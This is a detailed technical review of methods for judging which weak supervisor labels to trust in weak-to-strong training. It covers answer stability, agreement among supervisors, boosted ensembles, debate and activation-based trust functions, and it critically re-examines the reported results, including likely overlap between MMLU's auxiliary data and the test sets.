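The full runs used every version of the selected questions. With five versions per question, for example, the filtered set would be two and a half times the size of the naive one. These are the students' accuracies in percent, with filtering first and reweighting second.

| Supervisor → student | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | 82.7 / 81.9 | 50.0 / 48.1 | 76.5 / 79.6 | 6.2 / 6.1 |
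| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | 86.1 / 85.9 | 45.8 / 50.7 | 82.0 / 80.8 | 7.1 / 7.1 |
| Llama2-7B → Llama3-8B | 86.1 / 84.8 | 47.6 / 50.5 | 80.9 / 77.8 | 7.4 / 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | 90.0 / 89.9 | 60.3 / 59.7 | 85.9 / 84.1 | 10.5 / 12.4 |

The extra data helped on HellaSwag, where both methods now beat naive training in all four pairings. In the last pairing, their students did slightly better than the one trained on true labels, which scored 89.1%. That comparison favours the weak labels, because the true-label student was trained on only one version of each question.

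The clearest failure was on MMLU, where Mistral-7B scored 45.8% after the full filtered run, compared with 50.9% after both naive training and the equal-size filtered run. Yet with the same supervisor and dataset, the extra data in the full run raised Llama2-13B from 44.6% to 50.0%. The reason for these opposite effects is unclear, but one possibility is that results varied by several points between training runs.

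Guo and Yang report one accuracy for each case, without repeated runs, so readers cannot check this. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. All their models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The consistent direction of the equal-size results is still better evidence than any one difference, but the 16 cases are not independent tests because they share four datasets and two supervisors.

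The GSM8K results are especially uninformative. The prompt required the numerical answer on the first line and a short explanation on the second, so the model had to answer before working through the problem. Even students trained on true labels scored no more than 12.6%.

### Ten solutions to the same problem

Shi and colleagues used models that were much better at mathematics, and had the supervisor sample ten step-by-step solutions to each training question. They took the most common final answer as the label and its share of the ten as the reliability score, so seven matching answers would give a score of 70%. They kept the labels that met a cutoff and fine-tuned all the student's weights on them.

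The students were Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B. Before filtering, their training sets contained 7,000 questions from GSM8K or 6,000 from the harder MATH dataset. The supervisors were small instruction-tuned models from the same two families, which Shi and colleagues did not fine-tune on the task. The table shows the accuracies in percent at the best cutoff in each setting.

| Supervisor → student | Test | Supervisor | Naive | Filtered | True labels | PGR, naive → filtered |
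|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 7% → 99% |
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 36% → 113% |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B | GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 75.7 | 51% → 83% |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B | MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 19.6 | 66% → 120% |

The paper's main text gives Llama 3's naive accuracy on MATH as 18.2%, but its tables give 27.2%, and only 27.2% agrees with the stated PGR of 36%. The gain was therefore about 7 points, not the 16 implied by the main text.

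These gains are more impressive than those of Guo and Yang for two reasons. The naive students already outperformed their supervisors, so the gains did not come from repairing a collapse. The filtered students also trained on fewer questions than the naive ones, which would normally hurt their performance.

The GSM8K gains of 5.1 and 8.7 points are also too large to come from the choice of test questions alone. The MATH results are less certain. That test had only 500 problems, so the standard error of a difference between two students is 2.5 to 3 points. The figures also come from the cutoff that did best on the test, and some stricter cutoffs did worse than naive training. The best DeepSeek student's apparent advantage over true labels disappeared on a larger test of 5,000 MATH problems, where it scored 20.0% and the student trained on true labels scored 20.1%.

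Shi and colleagues also had the models answer without showing any working. On GSM8K, the naive student then scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6%, although it scored 30.9% with true labels. This supports the suspicion that the answer-first prompt weakened Guo and Yang's GSM8K experiments.

### Voting or filtering?

The gains could have come from better labels as well as better selection, because the filtered student learned from the most common of ten answers, which is often more accurate than a single answer. Measuring the effect of the filter alone would require training a student on the majority answers to all the questions, and Shi and colleagues did not report one.

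The loosest cutoff kept any answer that appeared in at least three of the ten solutions. It probably excluded few questions on GSM8K, so it comes closest to showing the effect of voting without filtering. With this cutoff, Llama 3 gained 4.2 of its 5.1 points on GSM8K, and DeepSeek gained 6.3 of its 8.7, so voting may explain most of the improvement there. On MATH, Llama 3 improved only with stricter filtering.

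*SwS* (2025), a study of training on synthetic mathematics problems, measured how voting and filtering each affected label accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model answered each of 500 MATH problems eight times. Its individual answers were correct 80.6% of the time, and its most common answer to each problem was correct 85.4% of the time. On the 444 problems where at least four of the eight answers agreed, the most common answer was correct 94.4% of the time.

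These percentages imply that the filter dropped about 48 wrong labels and only 8 correct ones, a far better ratio than the confidence filter achieved on the tissue images. The two tasks are very different, but the result shows that self-consistency can be good at separating right answers from wrong ones when the supervisor is good at the task.

In *SwS*, the student improved from 92.0% to 93.6% on GSM8K after training on labels filtered for stable answers. The training data had also gone through other filters, so the gain doesn't show that this one helped. The nominally weak teacher also scored higher than the untrained student on GSM8K and on six of the seven topics in MATH.

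Outside mathematics, Shi and colleagues ran one small test, on SciQ science questions. The first stage raised the accuracy of two Qwen students by 0.4 and 0.8 points over naive training. This test did not evaluate self-consistency, because they filtered by the supervisor's output scores instead of by repeated answers.

### Wrong answers that never change

A stability filter can't remove a mistake that the supervisor makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer.

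They then tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. It is close to Guo and Yang's score, except that the prompt stays the same. Its AUC for telling wrong answers from correct ones was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing.

The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, because an error repeated in every sample has zero entropy and no correct answer can have less. The frequency of these errors is more informative. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more frequent.

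If that holds for weak supervisors, the filter becomes less useful as the supervisor improves, because it can't detect a growing share of the supervisor's remaining mistakes. The mistakes that get through may also be unusually harmful, since a student can learn systematic errors more easily than scattered ones.

Tan and colleagues only repeated the same question, so some of their self-consistent errors might have changed under rewording, such as those caused by a preference for the first option. But agreement across different prompts doesn't guarantee correctness either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied the same concept across related prompts. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This result doesn't contradict the finding that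 a supervisor's stable answers are more often right, because it compares different models, whereas a filter compares labels from a single model. It is, however, a reason not to choose a supervisor because its answers are stable.

### Has anyone repeated the results?

Nobody seems to have directly replicated either result. Shi and colleagues, who cite Guo and Yang's filter, come closest to replicating Guo and Yang's result. Their experiments used larger models and a better mathematics prompt, and they support the general idea of keeping the questions that a supervisor answers consistently. They don't test reordered options, paraphrased questions or the weighting formula.

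The 2026 comparison of filters by Uzunoğlu and colleagues was the most obvious place for a replication. They mention entropy and self-consistency as earlier signals of reliability, but tested neither reworded prompts nor repeated sampling. The computation required may be one reason. Sampling ten solutions to each of 7,000 questions produces 70,000 solutions, while their trust function needs only one pass per question. Without those tests, no experiment has yet compared stability with the supervisor's probability or its internal activations on the same weak labels and with the same student.

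## Did agreement among several supervisors identify better labels?

A supervisor that makes the same mistake every time can pass any test of stable answers. A different supervisor may not make that mistake, so disagreement between the two could expose it. Researchers have used several supervisors in three ways:

- Filtering keeps only the labels on which the supervisors agree.
- Combining merges their answers into one label, by a vote or a weighted average, and keeps every example.
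- Routing picks one supervisor to trust on each example.

Combining several supervisors' labels can make them more accurate without showing which ones are wrong, so a gain from combining isn't evidence that agreement identifies correct labels.

### When agreement is informative

Suppose two supervisors each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the supervisors agree on 58% of the questions. If we keep only those questions, the purity (the share of labels that are correct) is 49/58, or about 84%.

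If the supervisors share more of their mistakes, they agree more often but their agreement means less:

| Questions on which both are wrong | Questions on which they agree | Purity of the agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent errors) | 58% | 84% |
| 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 30% (identical errors) | 100% | 70% |

Agreement is more informative when there are more possible answers. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly, two mistaken supervisors pick the same wrong option only a third of the time, and the share of agreed labels that are correct rises to 94%.

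The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on whether the supervisors' errors are independent. If three supervisors each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, their majority is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when their errors are identical. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote with independent errors lowers accuracy to 35%.

Real supervisors fall between these extremes. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* used five small models from different families, fine-tuned to judge answers to science questions. The models were right 71% of the time on average. With independent errors, any two would agree on about 59% of the questions, but they agreed on about 75%. By the arithmetic above, a typical pair was wrong together on about 16% of the questions, twice the rate expected from independent errors. The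 labels on which a pair agreed would be about 78% accurate, compared with 86% if errors were independent.

At this level of agreement, the supervisors complement each other to some extent, but much less than independent supervisors would, although the paper describes the agreement as low and concludes that they complement each other well. Some of the overlap is probably unavoidable, because a question that is hard for one small model tends to be hard for the others.

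### Agreement as a filter

In their multiple-choice comparison, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested an agreement filter, which kept questions on which two independent weak supervisors gave the same answer. The students and the training set size were the same as for the confidence filters. The table gives the students' average accuracies in percent.

| Supervisor → student | Naive | Agreement | Difference | True labels |
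|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-1B | 49.0 | 49.2 | +0.2 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-7B | 69.3 | 70.9 | +1.6 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 76.7 | +2.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 59.7 | +0.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 74.1 | +0.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 77.2 | −1.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 82.9 | −0.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 85.1 | −0.9 | 87.0 |

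Agreement among supervisors raised the accuracy of all three OLMo2 students but lowered the accuracy of the three largest Qwen3 students. It beat plain log-probability in three pairings, tied with it in one and did worse in four. Log-probability with five worked examples in the prompt beat agreement in all eight pairings.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the losses, because in the calculation above the agreed labels are as accurate as the rest even when the supervisors make identical errors. A more likely explanation is that two small models agree mostly on easy questions, which teach a large student little. This remains a guess without a figure for the share of agreed labels that were correct.

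The filter also needed two supervisors to answer every question, while naive training needed one. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether using the extra computation to run one larger supervisor would have worked better.

### Supervisors trained on each other's mistakes

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, did not start with independent supervisors. They trained them in sequence, using a version of AdaBoost, an established method for building an accurate classifier out of inaccurate ones:

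1. Fine-tune a small model on labelled examples.
2. Find the tokens (words or pieces of words) that it gets wrong in the answers, and give them more weight.
3. Train another copy of the small model on a sample drawn according to these weights, so that it concentrates on the earlier mistakes.
4. Repeat, and stop if a new model does no better than the pretrained one.
5. To label a new question, add up the models' probabilities for each next token, giving more accurate models more influence.

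The influence of a model is

α = ln((1 − ε) / ε) + ln(ε₀ / (1 − ε₀)),

where ε is its weighted error rate and ε₀ is the error rate of the pretrained model. If ε₀ is 60%, a model with an error rate of 30% gets a weight of 1.25, one at 50% gets 0.41, and one at 60% gets zero.

These weights come from true labels and are the same for every question. EnsemW2S therefore doesn't estimate which weak labels are correct, and the student trains on all of them. Any gain should come from better labels, but the accuracies don't entirely fit that explanation.

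For yes-or-no science questions, Agrawal and colleagues used ordinary AdaBoost, which weights whole examples, and built ensembles of two to ten supervisors. The table shows results in percent for the student Qwen1.5-1.8B. The averages cover all nine ensemble sizes.

| Supervisor | Accuracy of one supervisor | Average of ensembles | Student of one supervisor | Average student of ensembles | Best student of ensembles |
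|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 64.6 | 71.1 | 73.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 64.9 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 66.4 | 67.8 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 67.3 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 76.1 |

With GPT-2, the supervisors' accuracy rose by less than a point, but the student's rose by 6.5 points. With GPT-2 Large, the supervisors improved slightly more, but the average student got worse.

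The last column also shows why the published gains are too optimistic. Agrawal and colleagues plotted the ensemble size that produced the best student, which nobody could choose without true labels. For GPT-2 Large, this choice turns an average loss of 0.8 points into a gain of 1.7. Their headline improvement of "up to 14%" is the GPT-2 result, where the best student gained 8.8 points, or 14% of the original 64.6.

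The same mismatch appeared on Quartz, a dataset of two-choice questions about how one quantity affects another, with models from the Pythia family. In the six pairings whose supervisor was clearly better than guessing, the ensemble changed label accuracy on the student's training questions by between −0.6 and +0.5 points, but all six students improved, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Choosing the best ensemble size probably accounts for some of their improvement. The ensembles also predicted individual tokens slightly better, which may have helped, and their remaining mistakes may have been harder for the student to imitate. Agrawal and colleagues tested neither explanation.

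When the supervisors trained on easy science questions and labelled hard ones, all nine ensembles gave the Qwen student lower accuracy than the single supervisor did. GPT-2's labels were right only 36% of the time in this setting, well below chance.

### A closer look at the weights

Agrawal and colleagues' 2025 revision of the paper used up to five Qwen2.5-3B supervisors and a Qwen2.5-7B student. The supervisors trained on the true labels for one half of each dataset and then labelled the other half. The student trained on both halves, so it also had the true labels that the supervisors had trained on. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the sixth column is the accuracy of a 7B model trained only on the half with true labels.

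| Dataset | One supervisor | Ensemble | Student of one | Student of ensemble | 7B, supervisors' data only | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 59.4 |
| Quartz | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 83.5 | 88.8 |
| Math-mc | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 65.9 |

Better labels explain the student's improvement well here. The ensemble was 2.3 to 4.0 points more accurate than one supervisor, and the student trained on its labels gained 2.0 to 3.2 points. Adding the ensemble's labels to the true ones also improved the 7B model by 2.1 to 4.6 points, while adding a single supervisor's labels improved it by at most 1.5 points, and not at all on Math-mc.

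The models' agreement alone did not produce this. When Agrawal and colleagues gave five 3B models equal weight, their combined accuracy on three datasets was 1.3 to 5.4 points below that of a single model. With 1.5B models, equal weights changed accuracy by at most one point on the same datasets. The useful information was in the weights, which came from true labels.

Agrawal and colleagues compare the ensemble with a 7B model of similar total size trained on the supervisors' data. The ensemble scored 1.0 to 1.7 points higher. They did not use the 7B model to label data for a student, so the experiment doesn't compare an ensemble with a single supervisor that needs as much compute. The compute needed for labelling grows in proportion to the number of models, since each one has to process every question.

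### Inferring reliability from agreement

Agreement can in principle reveal how accurate each supervisor is, with no true labels at all. For two supervisors i and j answering yes-or-no questions, let cᵢⱼ be twice their rate of agreement minus one, and let aᵢ be twice supervisor i's accuracy minus one. If their errors are independent and equally common for both answers, cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. Three supervisors give three such equations, which can be solved for each accuracy:

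a₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃)

If every pair agrees on 58% of questions, each c is 0.16, so a₁ is 0.4 and the accuracy is 70%, as in the earlier example. Pairs of the five real supervisors agreed on roughly 75%, which gives an accuracy of 85% under the formula, but their actual average was 71%. The estimate was too high because the formula treats agreement on wrong answers as evidence of accuracy.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* tested FlyingSquid, a more elaborate method of this kind that can also model correlations between supervisors. FlyingSquid converts the supervisors' answers into one probabilistic label. The simplest alternative trained the student on every supervisor's label, using a sum of the losses with weights set in advance.

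In the paper's own method, the student outputs a positive number for each answer, representing the evidence for it. If the numbers are 8 for "correct" and 2 for "incorrect", the student predicts an 80% chance that the answer is correct. The main loss depends only on this percentage, so outputs of 80 and 20 would give the same loss as 8 and 2. A separate penalty discourages strong evidence for an answer that contradicts the label. The student's output can therefore show uncertainty about an example, but the method doesn't directly score the weak labels for correctness.

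The supervisors had 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters and the student, Qwen-7B, had 7.7 billion. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with and without the auxiliary confidence loss. This loss is a term that rewards the student for sticking to its own predictions.

| Supervision | Three supervisors | Three, with auxiliary loss | Five supervisors | Five, with auxiliary loss |
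|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor | 80.8 | 84.1 | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Weighted sum of losses | 81.6 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| FlyingSquid | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Bayesian method | 81.9 | 85.0 | 83.1 | 86.6 |

FlyingSquid never beat the simple sum by more than 0.2 points, and was slightly worse with three supervisors. This is a weak test of inferred reliability, because the five supervisors' accuracies ranged only from 68.5% to 73.1%. Even knowing those accuracies exactly would have given little reason to prefer one supervisor over another.

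The Bayesian method clearly beat the sum only when training used the student's own predictions, so its gain can't be attributed to agreement among the supervisors alone.

Without the auxiliary loss, using all five supervisors was no better than using the best one, but finding the best one requires true labels. Students trained by each supervisor alone averaged 80.9%, so someone who didn't know which supervisor was best would have gained about 2.3 points on average by using all five. The paper has no single supervisor the size of all five combined, about 5.7 billion parameters.

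In a second experiment, training the student on one answer chosen by the supervisors' combined probabilities worked less well than training it on all their separate answers. The task was slot filling, in which a model extracts details such as a restaurant's name from a request to a home assistant. In "joint decoding", each supervisor proposed five answers, and the student learned only the answer with the highest combined probability under all the supervisors. The student, Llama-2-7B, reached an F1 score of 70.3 with three supervisors but only 67.1 with five. Training on all the separate answers gave 71.1 with three supervisors and 71.6 with five.

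### Choosing a specialist for each image

The right answer can lose a vote when only one supervisor gives it. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) therefore trained specialists for different kinds of images and tried to select the right specialist for each image. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained groups of two, four and eight specialists. In the group of eight, each specialist covered 125 classes. The supervisors used features from AlexNet, an image model from 2012, and the student used features from the much stronger DINOv2.

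The student itself does the selecting:

1. Train the student on labels from one generalist supervisor.
2. For each image, pick the specialist whose output is closest to the student's current prediction.
3. Train the student on that specialist's label, which may differ from the student's prediction.
4. Repeat with a larger group of narrower specialists.

The idea is that a student may recognize a dog in a picture before it can name the breed, and can then learn the breed from the specialist on dogs.

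With perfect selection, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. With the student's selections, the increase was about two-thirds as large. Perfect selection is a generous standard, though, because it rules out the 875 classes outside the chosen specialist's 125.

Liu and Alahi also filtered the labels with two consistency tests. They trained a separate "local" student on each specialist's labels, then discarded a label if the local student's prediction disagreed with either the specialist or the main student. The tests required agreement only within the top three classes. Filtering with these tests avoids having to guess what share of the labels is wrong.

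The PGR on ImageNet was more than 15% higher with eight specialists and the consistency tests than with the generalist alone. On DomainNet, which contains images in six styles, such as sketches and paintings, six specialists and the tests raised the PGR by 17% when the labels were single classes and by 14% when they were probabilities. The specialists helped even without the tests, and adding the tests raised the PGR further in every setting Liu and Alahi tried.

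This is the best evidence among these methods that estimating reliability helped, although the estimate came from students, not a vote of the supervisors. More accurate labels and better selection both contributed.

The comparison with the generalist was uneven. Liu and Alahi gave the generalist only one pass through the training images, to keep it weak. If each specialist also had one pass through its own classes, the three groups of specialists added three more passes in total. A generalist trained for four passes would have been a fairer comparison, and Liu and Alahi's tests showed that students did better under more accurate generalists.

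### Debate between stronger models

Additional models can also help a supervisor without producing labels. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used one copy of Qwen-7B to explain why an answer to a science question was correct and another to explain why it was wrong. After several rounds in which each copy responded to the other's explanation, the weak supervisor chose the label based on both final explanations.

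The student trained on the labels that resulted from debate, so debate was meant to make the labels more accurate rather than to identify the wrong ones. Debate also used two models much larger than a typical weak supervisor, which makes it a poor comparison with a single supervisor. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains from this work as limited.

Lang and colleagues (2025) later combined debate with an ensemble of weak models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite this work as one of the methods whose students outperformed their supervisors but did worse than students trained on true labels.

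### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

All these methods try to produce or select more accurate labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that this can be the wrong goal, because a student doesn't inherit all of its supervisor's errors. In their simplest case, the student can represent some patterns in the labels but not others. It learns the errors that fit patterns it can represent and filters out the rest. Measured as average squared errors,

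supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = floor + inherited part

Suppose the floor, which is the error the student would have with true labels, is 2. A supervisor with an inherited part of 3 and a filtered part of 1 has an error of 4 and produces a student with an error of 5 (2 + 3). A supervisor with an inherited part of 1 and a filtered part of 5 is less accurate, with an error of 6, but produces a better student, with an error of 3 (2 + 1).

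In Li and Cai's example, supervisors with an average error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Similarly, weights that minimise the supervisors' combined error can be far from the best ones for the student, because they may nearly exclude a supervisor whose large errors would not have affected the student.

Li and Cai also prove that agreement alone can't identify the better supervisor, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They construct two supervisors and two possible versions of the truth. Each supervisor gives the same answers in both versions, so their agreement is the same too. In one version, the first supervisor has an error of 3.25 and the second has 11.25, while in the other these figures are reversed. Some true labels could identify the better supervisor, and the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ,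 not on the size of the student's representation.

The proofs apply to squared error and to students that learn linearly, such as a linear classifier on fixed features, but not to full fine-tuning of a language model. They show that accuracy can mislead, but not how often it does in practice.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* provides a small practical test of whether an individual supervisor's accuracy predicts its student's performance. On the yes-or-no science questions, without the auxiliary loss, ranking the five supervisors by accuracy gives the same order as ranking their students. On slot filling, the supervisors' F1 scores predicted their students' scores poorly. Pythia-1.4B and TinyLlama had nearly equal F1 scores of 68.0 and 67.6, but their students scored 70.2 and 66.7. BLOOM-1B1 was the worst supervisor, at 65.1, yet its student scored 69.0, the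 second-best result, although its scores varied more between runs.

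## Did the supervisor's internal activations reveal more than its stated confidence?

Confidence, stability and agreement scores all come from a supervisor's outputs, but its internal activations may contain information that the outputs don't. For example, a model's activations while writing a fluent but wrong solution may differ from those while writing a correct one, even if the model assigns both solutions the same probability. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, the neural trust function, to detect such differences.

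Unlike the other estimates, a trust function needs some true labels, because the network learns from the supervisor's answers marked as right or wrong. The method therefore suits cases where true labels exist for a related task but not for the one the student has to learn.

### From activation to filter

The method has five steps:

1. Have the supervisor answer questions from a labelled "source" dataset. For each answer, save the activation in the model's last layer at the final token of the output. For Qwen3-0.6B, this is a list of 1,024 numbers.
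2. Mark each answer as right or wrong, using the true labels.
3. Train a small network to predict the mark from the activation. Its output is a score between 0 and 1.
4. Have the supervisor answer the unlabelled "target" questions. Each answer is a weak label, and the network scores it from its activation.
5. Keep the labels with the highest scores and train the student on them.

The final token is a sensible choice because the model computes its activation from everything that came before, including the question and the whole answer. The networks are tiny compared with language models, with four layers of 512 units for multiple choice and chess and eight layers of 1,024 for mathematics. The supervisor already processes each target question to label it, so scoring the labels adds almost no computation.

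The source of the true labels differed by domain. For multiple choice, the network trained on MMLU and scored answers to questions from five other datasets. For mathematics, it trained on MATH and scored solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, except in the experiment with the Llama student, where it trained on the easier GSM8K and scored solutions to MATH problems. For chess, it trained on labelled lichess puzzles and scored moves for other lichess puzzles.

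### How well the scores predicted correctness

The table shows how well each trust function ranked the labels, and what percentage of the labels it kept were correct.

| Target data | Supervisor | AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, five datasets | OLMo2-1B | 0.89 | 92.9 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 97.5 |
| Omni-MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 68.5 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 67.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 72.6 |
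| MATH | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 95.4 |
| Chess | OLMo2-1B | 0.93 | 93.0 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 95.3 |

These rankings are good. Purity varied far more than AUC did, probably mostly because of how many labels each filter kept. Gemma solved 43.5% of the MATH test problems, so about 3,300 of its roughly 7,500 training labels were probably correct, and the filter kept only the 500 top-ranked ones. For Omni-MATH, the number kept depended on the number of correct labels, so the filter had to include labels much further down its ranking, where right and wrong answers are mixed.

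Qwen3-0.6B solved 6.9% of the chess test puzzles, but a larger share of its labels must have been correct in the trust function's validation set. If the share had also been 6.9%, giving every label a score of 0.069 would have produced a Brier score of 0.064. The trust function ranked labels well and had a calibration error of only 0.02, so it should have had a lower (better) Brier score than that, but its score was 0.113. The filter still improved the labels, but probably not from 7% correct to 95%.

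There is no AUC or purity figure for the confidence scores, so the only evidence that activations were more informative is how well the students trained on each selection performed.

### Where in the model the information was

The researchers compared different activations from the supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, on chess puzzles, using 50,000 labelled puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing. AUC rose with depth, from 0.77 at the first layer to 0.89 at the fifth and 0.96 at the last. Averaging the activations over all the answer's tokens lowered the AUC to 0.77.

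AUC was 0.74 at the last token of the question, before the supervisor had written a move. The activation there can only reflect the puzzle, including how hard it is for the supervisor. Much of the final score's accuracy therefore depended on the supervisor's answer, or at least on computation while it was writing the answer.

The useful information also fitted into a small part of the activation. When the researchers compressed the 1,024 numbers to 16 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, AUC was still 0.87. With 256 numbers it was 0.93, slightly better than the 0.91 they got from all of them. (This test used different evaluation puzzles, so its figures don't line up with the 0.96 above.)

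The last layer may not be the best choice in other settings. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) trained similar networks on the activations of three 7-billion-parameter models, using multiple-choice questions. They trained the networks to predict how far each option's probability was from what it should be, and used the predictions to correct the models' answers. In the model they examined layer by layer, the middle layers worked best. They also averaged the activations over the answer's tokens, a method that did badly in the chess tests. Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose their layer and token from those chess tests, then used the same ones for multiple-choice questions and mathematics.

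### How many true labels did it need?

| Labelled puzzles | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.049 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.035 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.010 | 0.138 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 | 0.020 | 0.080 |

A hundred labelled puzzles were enough for a ranking well above chance, and accuracy was still rising at 50,000. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that trust functions do not need an especially large amount of data.

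The main chess trust functions probably trained on 50,000 labelled puzzles, in addition to the 10,000 used to fine-tune each supervisor. Anyone with 50,000 labelled puzzles could instead train the student on them directly, as in the "true labels" runs. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 student, direct training gave 52.9%, compared with 41.2% from filtered weak labels. For the largest Qwen3 student, the filtered labels were better, at 44.1% against 39.9%.

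The case for a trust function is stronger when true labels are scarce. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student trained on 1,000 true labels solved only 1.6% of the test puzzles, and one trained on 10,000 solved 28.4%. A trust function trained on 1,000 labels has an AUC of 0.84, which might be enough to pick out tens of thousands of mostly correct weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not train a student on labels chosen by such a function, which would have been the best test of the method's practical value.

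### Moving a trust function to another task

A trust function that worked only on the task it was trained for would be much less useful. The researchers therefore compared three cases, all evaluated on the five multiple-choice datasets:

| Source of the trust function's training labels | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.82 | 0.015 | 0.167 |
| MMLU | 0.92 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
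| Chess puzzles | 0.56 | 0.034 | 0.235 |

The function trained on chess was barely better than guessing, though its calibration error stayed low. The features that correlated with correct chess moves evidently did not correlate with correct answers to science questions. The chess supervisor had also been fine-tuned on puzzles, so if the multiple-choice activations came from the original model, the change of model may explain part of the drop.

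The researchers also failed to learn a more general signal. They trained a trust function on about a million of the supervisor's next-token predictions, both correct and incorrect, but it was unreliable on both next-token prediction and multiple-choice questions.

Surprisingly, a trust function trained on MMLU did better than one trained on the target dataset itself. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of data, because they had about 100,000 labelled examples from MMLU and typically 1,000 to 10,000 from each of the other datasets. This is plausible, since more labels did help in chess, but the results for the individual datasets suggest another explanation.

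### Did the trust function train on the target questions?

| Dataset | OLMo2-1B: AUC | Purity | Qwen3-0.6B: AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.996 | 98.1 | 0.998 | 99.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.998 | 99.0 | 0.997 | 99.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 100.0 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| SciQ | 0.781 | 92.0 | 0.851 | 98.0 |
| SocialIQA | 0.689 | 75.5 | 0.761 | 90.5 |

On ARC (two sets of school science questions) and OpenBookQA, the trust functions separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. On SciQ and SocialIQA they were much less accurate. Subject matter doesn't explain the difference, since SciQ also consists of science questions.

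The OpenBookQA scores are hard to believe as a measure of what the supervisor's activations reveal. The OLMo2 supervisor did little better than guessing on the test questions, so many of its correct answers must have been lucky. There is no obvious reason why its activations should differ between lucky and unlucky guesses. A network already trained on the same questions, with the answers marked, could easily tell which guesses were correct.

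MMLU's documentation shows how this could have happened. The benchmark has no training set of its own. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 questions, divided into a small development set for prompts, a validation set and a test set. The figure of 100,000 examples can't refer to these questions, but it is close to the size of a separate "auxiliary" training set distributed with the benchmark, which has 99,842 examples according to *hendrycks_test*, TensorFlow's catalogue entry for MMLU.

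According to the README in a Hugging Face copy of MMLU's data archive, the auxiliary set comes from other multiple-choice datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. Hugging Face's *mmmlu*, which holds the files from that copy, has one file each for easy ARC, hard ARC and OpenBookQA, but none named after SciQ or SocialIQA. The three datasets with near-perfect scores are therefore the same three that appear in the auxiliary set.

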